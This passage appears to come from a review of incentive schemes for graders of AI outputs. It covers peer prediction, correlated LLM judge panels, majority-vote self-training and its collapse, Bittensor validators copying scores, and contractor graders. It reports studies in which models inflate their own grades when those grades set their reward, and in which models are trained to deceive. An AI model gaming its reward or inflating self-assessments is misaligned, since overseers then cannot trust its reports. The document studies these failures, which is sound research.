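The new method did much better than the others on the comparisons of AI answers, but only slightly better than correlated agreement on the comments. Its main advantage was reliability. The older methods did well when few workers copied the model, but much worse as more workers copied it. On the comparisons of AI answers, the new method scored at least 0.77 in about nine out of ten trials, while the other three sometimes did worse than guessing. Even when the payer had the model's answers to only half the items, the new method did better than correlated agreement in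 almost every case.

These results are about detecting simulated cheats and don't show whether real graders would stop copying if their pay depended on the score. Zhang and colleagues also had to treat all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated.

A low score doesn't prove cheating either. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, and a grader who honestly agrees with the model on almost everything will look like someone who copied its answers. This problem will grow as models' judgements become more like people's, and the models in these tests are now several generations old.

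### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect

None of these experiments deals with graders who gain from a particular verdict because of who hired them. The best evidence on this comes from a trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013.

Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers checked some of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were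 accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants inspected under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

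The trial is strong evidence that graders' reports can depend on who hires and pays them. A similar conflict arises when the maker of an AI system chooses its own evaluator. However, the trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The checks also worked because a second team could measure the same chimney, whereas for many AI outputs a second grader can only give another judgement.

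## Experiments with AI models as graders

### How independent LLM judges are

Developers often build panels of LLM judges from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four tests of 1,000 items each. In two of the tests (MNLI and SNLI), the judges read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. For each item in these three tests, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. In the last test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI answers.

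Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates as the real judges on easy, medium and hard items, but made their mistakes independently. The table shows the percentage of items each panel got right.

| Test | Majority of the nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
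| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

The best single judge matched or beat the full panel every time. However, the best judge was not always the same one, and a payer needs some known correct answers to identify it. As described earlier, better ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Part of this gap arises because some items are hard for everyone. But even when Kohli divided the items into ten levels of difficulty, about two-thirds or more of the gap remained on every dataset.

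Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for two judges from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

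Kohli estimates that panels of people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three tests, about twice as many as the LLM judges. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten answers per item from the pooled answers of the 100 people, so the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. The comparison also favours people, because any slant that most of them share counts as correct. RewardBench avoids this problem by having fixed right answers, and the LLM judges' errors were still correlated there.

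Other research seems more favourable to panels. Kohli discusses a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli argues that a panel can beat a typical judge by smoothing out individual quirks, but still do worse than the best judge because the other votes dilute that judge's. A method called CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, models what the judges have in common and reduced errors in the combined verdict by up to 25%. Kohli did not test CARE but expects it to face the same limit as other methods.

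### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction to models that write long answers to questions. Each round involves three models. One, called the source, gives an answer. A second, the expert, uses this answer to predict the answer of a third, the target. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. For example, if reading the source's answer leads the expert to raise the probability of the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source scores ln 4, or 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 0.5%, the source scores −0.69.

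The participants take turns as source and target. Targets earn nothing, but a participant doesn't know which role it has, so it still has a reason to answer well. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if all the models share beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough participants and experts and they all come from the same varied population.

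To test the method in training, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert with only 135 million parameters. They trained the less truthful model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Using an LLM judge to choose the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

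The experiment shows that a very weak model can help select good training data. It provides less evidence about incentives, because the pairs were fixed in advance. The model could not try new answers and learn which untrue ones raised its score.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores distinguished honest models from copies told to deceive. The scores worked better when the participants were much larger than the expert, even over 100 times its size. LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can predict the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference; a weak expert depends on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more.

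Detecting deception is different from recognising correct answers. The table shows the correlation between the scores and whether answers were correct, for experts and judges of different sizes (in billions of parameters).

| Method | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

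With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore did well in a subject where answers are easy to check, and poorly in some where a payer would need it more.

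The scores can also fail when many participants are dishonest. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher than two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. When only one model switched from honesty to deception, its score generally fell, whatever the others did, which is all the theory guarantees.

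Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. They used models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small experts still did better. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF. But the deceptive models in these tests were not trying to raise one another's scores, so the tests provide little evidence about deliberate collusion.

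### Judges paid by the determinant rule

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use Kong's determinant rule to pay three LLM judges, each with about 7 billion parameters. The judges assess whether another model's answers are correct. After a batch of eight questions, the rule pays each judge according to how its reports relate to the others'. An algorithm then makes better-paid verdicts more likely, without changing the models' weights, and repeats this ten times. The final answer is the one the majority supports.

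The method answered more questions correctly than four alternatives, each of which also used a majority vote of the three judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Best alternative | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. On the other benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the two weaker judges. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, one rose from 57.2% to 86.2% and the other from 59.8% to 86.0%, while the strongest judge rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%.

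These gains may have little to do with the determinant. The new method lets the judges influence one another before they vote, so weak judges could improve under many payment rules by moving towards a strong judge's views. Paying the three judges simply for agreeing with one another would have been a more informative comparison, but none of the four alternatives did this.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges' behaviour converges to honesty, but they assume that the judges start close to a truthful policy and that each update keeps them close to it. This assumption rules out the determinant rule's other equilibria, such as the one in which every judge approves everything. The judges' final behaviour therefore depends on how they start, so the payer needs evidence that they start out honest.

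The proof that honesty is each judge's best choice has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the judges process each question separately, but Kohli's judges also worked separately and their errors were strongly correlated. In this experiment, two of the three judges and the model they were grading were all based on Qwen models.

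### Information scores under attack

In 2024, researchers began using language models to extend peer prediction to written reports, such as reviews of scientific papers. In GPPM, a method by Lu and colleagues, a review scores well if it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) introduced GEM, which builds on GPPM and estimates the mutual information between texts. Both methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which some AI companies don't provide.

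Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose a score that avoids this requirement. They ask an LLM whether two texts are responses to the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score, called TVD-MI, is

share of real pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1.

If the LLM correctly labels 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. If it labels every pair "same source", the score is 0. Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the score compares agreement on the same item with agreement on different items.

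They chose TVD-MI because it is easier to verify when someone may be manipulating the texts. In the worst case, the amount of ordinary mutual information that a sample can safely establish grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so doubling the sample adds at most two bits. The same argument places almost no limit on how much TVD-MI a sample can establish, because TVD-MI can never exceed 1.

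Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each of ten tasks, they told a model to respond in about 30 ways, some faithful to the source and others distorted or lazy. They then checked how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair containing one faithful text and one bad one. Chance would give 0.5. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.73 when asked about shared sources and 0.66 when asked to judge quality using reference text.

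They also altered the texts in ways that left the meaning unchanged. The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Alteration | Mutual information | GPPM | TVD-MI | LLM judge with reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Changing the case of some letters | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Adding formatting tags | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Padding the end with X's | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
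| Inserting a repeated pattern | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

TVD-MI remained the most accurate throughout. A judge without reference text did no better than chance.

However, all four alterations raised the TVD-MI scores, by between 0.03 and 0.11. Graders paid by this score could therefore earn more by adding the same meaningless pattern to their reports. The theoretical guarantee covers a grader who changes only their own report, but not graders who all make the same change. Older rules have the same weakness, which lets graders profit from a shared low-effort signal. Robertson and Koyejo did not test attackers who deliberately maximise their overlap.

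TVD-MI did not always beat ordinary judges either. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated two of the tasks with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the judge with reference text separated good responses from bad ones better than TVD-MI did. On peer reviews, TVD-MI scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

A payer with only one model can compare the model's reports with those from other runs of the same model. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes running the model twice on the same item. If the reports differ, the score is −1. If they match, the payer runs the model on new items until it gives that report again, and the score is the number of new runs minus 1. Robertson proves that the average score measures how much the reports reveal about the item.

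A model that approves everything scores 0, but a verdict can reveal something about the item without being correct. A payer using this score would reward consistency, including consistent mistakes. In the running example, a careful grader whose mistakes vary from run to run would average about 0.35. A grader that approved every answer above the median length would average 1, because its verdict on a given answer would never change.

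### Training a model on its own majority vote

Some developers train a model using agreement among its own answers. In the procedure described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the developer samples several answers to a question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. When developers do this with the questions they want the model to solve, they call it test-time reinforcement learning. The graders are copies of one model, and they are rewarded only for agreement.

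It can work well at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which it raised the accuracy of a Qwen model's majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average improvement of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five sets of questions. The paper's own method, which can favour a correct minority over a larger wrong group, raised this to 21.7 points.

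The reward strengthens whichever answer is already the most common, even if it is wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question agree, the rest are scattered, and each round of training doubles the odds of the common answer. Its share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the model eventually gives only this answer if it stays the most common one throughout. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder.

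In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on the right answers, and sometimes better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Adjusting the training settings only delayed this collapse, which happened after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Small datasets were safer, and the researchers suggest using the method only on small sets of questions from one field.

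Other researchers found similar failures. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems became consistent in its answers much faster than one trained on the right answers, but this did not make it more accurate. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority vote fell sharply during training for all three models tested. It stayed stable when the researchers also used votes on reworded versions of the questions, perhaps because a mistake caused by the original wording is less likely to win both votes.

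### Why scattered mistakes do less harm

Wilson and colleagues explain why training on majority votes can succeed even when many of the votes are wrong. A training step combines the effects of many questions, so any one question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. Wrong votes largely cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, but they add up if they all push it the same way, and using more questions then does not help.

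To test this, they compared different rewards on the same set of answers from a small Qwen model. In the table, a value of 1 means that a reward pushes the model in the same direction as the right answers, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means that it pushes the model away. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
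| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Right answers, with some rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Right answers, with some rewards reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Right answers, with more rewards reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

The second and third rows have the same number of errors but very different effects. A panel that makes many unrelated mistakes may therefore be better for training a model than a more accurate panel that consistently favours an irrelevant feature, such as length.

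Training on the right answers still produced a better model than training on majority votes. After 20 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with the right answers. The accuracy of its single answers rose much more, by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with the right answers. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably.

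This finding is compatible with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues studied only short runs, and even in those, errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect majority votes to do worse when a model has misconceptions that affect many questions, or when training repeats the same questions.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as the results of running a program or checking a formal proof. These checks do not become less reliable as the model's confidence rises, but they exist only for some kinds of work.

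### Models that set their own reward

In the extreme case, a model grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward, so it can get the maximum reward by giving itself full marks for anything. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested whether small models would learn to do this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do simple sums and summarise news articles in one sentence.

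The training had three versions. In the first, the reward depended on a comparison with the right answer or a reference summary. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

The gap between grades and quality was largest for summaries, where it is least clear what counts as a good answer. When Llama set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed low, at about 0.05 on the same scale. With an outside reward, both were about 0.20. The gap was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral overrated its answers to sums but still got about 75% of them right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task.

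Comparing the second and third versions separates the effect of this incentive from ordinary overconfidence. For summaries, the models' grades were about 0.55 too high when they had no effect on the reward and about 0.92 too high when they determined it, so removing the incentive removed only part of the error. A developer who uses a model's own grades, even just for information, still has to check them against something else.

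### Applying these results to stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones in Kohli's panel are no longer the strongest available. Current models might have different error rates, and on the same questions they might collapse later or not at all.

The failures are still informative because they follow from the rewards. A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself earns the most by awarding full marks, however capable it is, and a stronger model may be better at discovering this. The successes are less reassuring, because a small model that behaves well under a payment rule may not have found a way to exploit it. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when these don't affect the reward, for example to influence whether people use the models.

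Another limitation of much of the research on majority votes is its reliance on Qwen models. Wilson and colleagues mention earlier work showing that these models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the models' early gains may therefore be weak evidence about majority voting.

Greater accuracy might not make judges' errors more independent either. Across Kohli's four tests, the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%, but the correlation between the judges' errors stayed between 0.33 and 0.44. Both were highest on RewardBench. Kohli compared the same judges on different tests, so this is only indirect evidence about newer models. A payer can measure the correlation for a new panel with fairly little data, since Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 items with known answers.

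## Evidence from networks and annotation platforms in use

Graders on live networks and annotation platforms have months to learn what pays, and often have more money at stake than people in experiments. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, reports that the network's validators share rewards on the order of millions of dollars a month. The behaviour of graders on these systems is good evidence of what a payment rule encourages. But nobody assigns them to different rules at random, and outsiders seldom know the true quality of the work being graded.

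### How Bittensor combines scores

In Bittensor, validators score the work of miners and earn tokens for scores close to the consensus. The network combines the scores in each subnet about every 72 minutes, using a procedure called Yuma Consensus. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the formulas.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and give one miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The average weighted by stake would be 0.41, but Yuma first caps each score at the highest level that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. Here the cap is 0.3, because validators with 60% of the stake gave 0.3 or more, but only the validator with 25% gave a higher score. Yuma therefore cuts the 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the combined score to 0.26. The miner's pay is proportional to this combined score.

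The validators' own pay depends on the same calculation. Each validator receives a share of the rewards linked to this miner, in proportion to its stake multiplied by its score after the cut. (The network also smooths these shares over time.)

| Stake | Score given | Score after the cut | Share of rewards linked to this miner | Share divided by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.77 |
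| 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 29% | 1.15 |

The validator that gave 0.2 earns less per token because it scored the miner below the consensus. The one that gave 0.9 earns nothing for the 0.6 above the consensus. Because a validator's scores for all miners must add up to 1, it would have earned more by dividing that 0.6 among other miners. Under simplifying assumptions, Opentensor shows that a validator earns the most in a single round by submitting the consensus, whatever it thinks of the work.

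The ceiling limits high scores but not low ones. If the largest validator gave this miner 0 instead of 0.2, the combined score would fall from 0.26 to 0.18. That validator would lose its share of the rewards linked to the miner, but might accept the loss if it owned a competing miner.

### Who holds the stake and who gets the rewards

Yuma protects miners from a group of validators only if the group holds a minority of the stake, so it matters how many validators hold most of the stake. Lui and Sun analysed about 6.7 million records from 121,567 wallets (accounts) in 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

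Many of these wallets belong to miners, whose stake gives them no influence over the scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet and received 69% of the rewards.

Lui and Sun also report the sum of the validators' squared shares of the stake, a standard measure of concentration. The median was 0.06. If validators' errors were independent, a stake-weighted average would be about as precise as an equally weighted average of 17 validators (1/0.06). In the most concentrated subnet, the sum was 0.47, equivalent to about two validators. These validator counts are only a rough guide because Yuma is not a simple average, and any copying would lower them.

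Lui and Sun tested whether rewards follow quality by calculating the correlation of rewards with stake and with "performance" in each subnet. A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and rewards | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and rewards | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

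The study concludes that stake determines rewards much more than quality does. But it measures performance by agreement. A validator performs well if its scores are close to the median, and a miner performs well if validators agree in trusting it. The study therefore shows that rewards depend more on stake than on agreement, but does not establish whether they follow quality. The strong link between validators' stake and rewards is also partly a result of Yuma paying them in proportion to their stake, so rewards per staked token would have been a better test.

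Lui and Sun recommend capping stakes at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to the historical data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. This recalculation assumes that large holders would not respond to the cap by splitting their tokens among several wallets.

The data end in February 2025, when Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so concentration may be different now.

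### Validators who copy the consensus

Bittensor makes validators' scores public so that anyone can check how it distributes tokens, according to its *Commit Reveal*. A validator can therefore wait for the others' scores, calculate the median weighted by stake, and submit that without looking at any work. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large validators did this and earned more per token than any single honest validator. Copiers had this advantage because they almost never disagreed with the other validators, as honest ones sometimes do.

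Copying can also spread. Token holders can lend their stake to a validator in return for part of its earnings, and they look for high returns. Taostats' *Weight Copying* describes the problem this creates for new validators, who need stake to earn well and good earnings to attract stake. Copying gives them good earnings immediately, and the stake they then attract adds weight to the copied scores.

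Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by basing more of validators' pay on agreement with the consensus. This would probably encourage copying, since copiers agree with the consensus more closely than anyone else.

Bittensor's own countermeasure is to have validators submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals and uses only after a set delay, so copiers can copy only old scores. Opentensor tested an early version in a simulation using about 46 hours of real scores and stakes from 30 subnets. The researchers added an imaginary validator, with 5% of the stake, that always submitted the latest visible consensus, and varied the delay up to about a day.

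In 20 of the subnets, a long enough delay brought the copier's earnings per token below the median validator's. A delay of 1.2 hours was enough in five of them, while two needed almost 23 hours. In the other ten, no delay the researchers tried was enough.

Even where the delay worked, the penalty was small. In five of the subnets where copying paid least, the copier still earned about 95% of what the median validator did. If honest scoring costs a validator more than 5% of its earnings, copying remains more profitable. A copier could instead lend its stake to an honest validator, which keeps 18% of the earnings by default. Lending would pay better only if copying earned less than 82% of the median, which happened in none of the 30 subnets. Opentensor therefore expected copiers to remain. Some of the real scores in the simulation may have come from copiers, so the median validator may not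 have been honest.

Hiding scores deters copying only if the scores soon go out of date. Opentensor's proof that copying loses money uses an example in which the right scores change at random, like a coin toss, in every round. Bittensor now warns subnet owners that if the ranking of miners is too stable, old scores remain accurate and nothing can prevent copying. It advises them to choose tasks on which miners have to keep improving. Longer delays also make good new miners wait longer for recognition, and the network may remove them before they get it.

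A delay also does not stop validators from sharing scores privately, or from all relying on the same low-effort signal. *Proof of Weights*, by Inference Labs, a company that runs a subnet, points out that the network accepts submitted scores without verifying them. The company proposes that validators prove they did the scoring. Such a proof would expose a validator that did no work, but could not show that a validator's scoring method measures quality.

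Opentensor recommends peer prediction for work whose quality nobody can verify, including the rules by Miller and colleagues and by Shnayder and colleagues. It also mentions mixing in occasional tests with known answers, but leaves this for later work.

### Fines for straying from the median

Some designs take money from graders who disagree with the rest. *PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which people rent out their computers to run language models. A randomly chosen committee of validators scores each model's answers, and the median score becomes the verdict. A validator loses part of its stake if its score differs from the median by more than a set threshold.

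Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the fine is 10% of the stake. If five validators report 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.95, the median is 0.75 and only the last validator pays the fine. After ten such fines, it would have about 35% of its original stake left.

Liu, Cao and colleagues argue that persistent liars will eventually lose everything. Their proof assumes that fewer than a third of validators are dishonest and that the honest scores are close to the truth. If honest validators all overrate fluent but wrong answers, the median will be too high, and anyone who notices the mistakes will be fined. A dishonest validator can also avoid fines by keeping its exaggerations small enough to stay within the threshold.

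Another problem with PolyLink is that validators as a group earn more when scores are low. They receive a fixed part of the reward for each batch of answers, plus whatever the model's operator loses through a low score. With the settings in the paper, validators get 30% of the reward if the score is 1, 44% if it is 0.8 and 86% if it is 0.2. A validator acting alone can hardly move the median, but if all of them marked answers down together, they would earn more and none would pay a fine.

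Liu, Cao and colleagues ran PolyLink on 20 devices in China and Japan, mainly to measure its speed. They also tested whether two kinds of AI grader could recognise bad answers. A small model caught 33 of 50 bad answers and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 good ones, while a large language model caught 49 and wrongly flagged 6. They did not test the fines against corrupt validators, either in the live network or in a simulation.

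### Reducing the influence of graders who disagree

Proof of Quality also pays graders for being close to the consensus, but responds to disagreement by changing how much a grader's scores count. Tian, Ding and colleagues tested several versions of it for the company DGrid AI in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026). All their results come from simulations.

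Five small language models answered 200 questions and summarised 200 news articles. Five other models then graded the 2,000 results on a scale of 0 to 10 by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers estimated the true quality of each result by how much its wording overlapped with its reference. Each simulated round used one result and three of the graders.

After each round, the system multiplies a grader's weight by

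1 + λ(0.5 − d),

where d is the distance between the grader's score and the combined score, as a fraction of the scale, and λ controls how fast weights change. A grader that is 2 points away has a d of 0.2, so its weight goes up. Its weight falls only if it is more than 5 points away.

The researchers simulated four kinds of attack. Dishonest graders added random noise, made occasional large changes in either direction, lowered every score, or raised every score. The table shows how the average payment to the models being graded changed when 80% of the graders were dishonest.

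| Attack | Plain average | Median | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

Adjusting the graders' weights made almost no difference, and Tian and colleagues give two reasons. First, the system measures each grader's distance from a combined score that dishonest graders have helped to set. Second, most distances are well below half the scale, so nearly every grader's weight rises until it reaches the maximum.

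The median did worse than a plain average when dishonest graders all pushed in the same direction, because they were in the majority. The small changes in the first two rows are not very reassuring, since errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the average payment even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

The median was more useful when nobody was attacking. Across all five graders, its correlation with estimated quality was 0.75, the same as the best single grader's and higher than the plain average's 0.58. One grader tended to give better answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.49), and the median reduced its effect on the combined score.

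Paying graders for closeness to the combined score hardly distinguished this grader from the others. Its average closeness was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the other four averaged about 0.90 or 0.91. Total pay was highest when a grader worked alone, because its own scores then set the consensus. Average pay fell from 0.94 with one grader to 0.81 with five.

These figures also show that a threshold for fines like PolyLink's would be hard to choose. Even the four better graders were typically 9% to 10% of the scale away from the combined score, so they would often be fined under a 10% threshold, while a much wider one would let a determined liar avoid fines.

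### Pay and quality control for hired graders

Companies that hire people to grade AI outputs seldom pay by a formula. Most pay by the hour or the task and remove workers whose results look poor. The CWA survey of 160 data workers, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) helped to produce, is the best recent evidence on how this works in the United States. It includes interviews with 15 of the workers. The organisers are campaigning for better conditions and found participants through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

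An hourly wage often doesn't cover all the time a job requires. Of the workers surveyed, 85% had to be on call when there were no tasks, but only 30% were paid for that time. Just over half were not paid for taking the tests that qualify them for work.

Employers score workers on quality and speed. A man who graded search results for the contractor Telus said the company rated workers every week using quality control tasks. A worker at another contractor, GlobalLogic, described a target of 97% accuracy and instructions that did not cover many of the AI answers they had to grade. Only 14% of those surveyed thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear.

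A quality score may also measure agreement with a particular reviewer. A business expert who used to work on the platform Outlier said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. Managers advised people in this position to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. A grader who wants to keep working may then do better by guessing what reviewers like.

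Workers who perform poorly can lose access to tasks, which acts as a form of pay by results. In the survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, a three-month suspension like the one an Outlier worker described would cost about $5,700. If careful work lowers the chance of such a suspension from 2% to 1% a week, it is worth about $57 a week to the worker, or 13% of wages.

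However, this works only if being careful makes suspension less likely. The Outlier worker got the account back after a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason. Other workers said that platforms never explained their suspensions. As in the model by Ho and colleagues, whether it works depends on how workers believe the employer will judge them.

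Time limits can push workers in the opposite direction. About 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with any further viewing unpaid. Such limits give graders a strong reason to rely on signals they can check quickly.

Some tasks give graders a stake in the verdict. Another Outlier project gave workers two hours to make an AI model misbehave, and paid them nothing if they failed. A worker who is running out of time has a reason to report a doubtful case as a success.

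### The people who grade ChatGPT's replies

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on people who grade conversations for OpenAI, based on internal documents and interviews. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read users' real conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Their instructions are to look for accuracy and a suitable tone, and to discourage flattery.

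*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for letting AI do their work. One said colleagues used it "all the time" and that using it was the surest way to be removed quickly. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, said it prohibits language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

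Other contractors review graders' work to find offenders. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell graders what made them suspicious. The reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished unusually fast, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue.

These clues are more useful for written comments than for ratings. Someone who copies a chatbot's choice between two replies, waits a few minutes and writes a short comment in their own words would leave little trace. Statistical tests of the ratings, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, might help, but none appear in the reports. Reviewers can also mistake honest graders' writing for AI output, since some people naturally write like AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how many honest graders have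 lost work for this reason.

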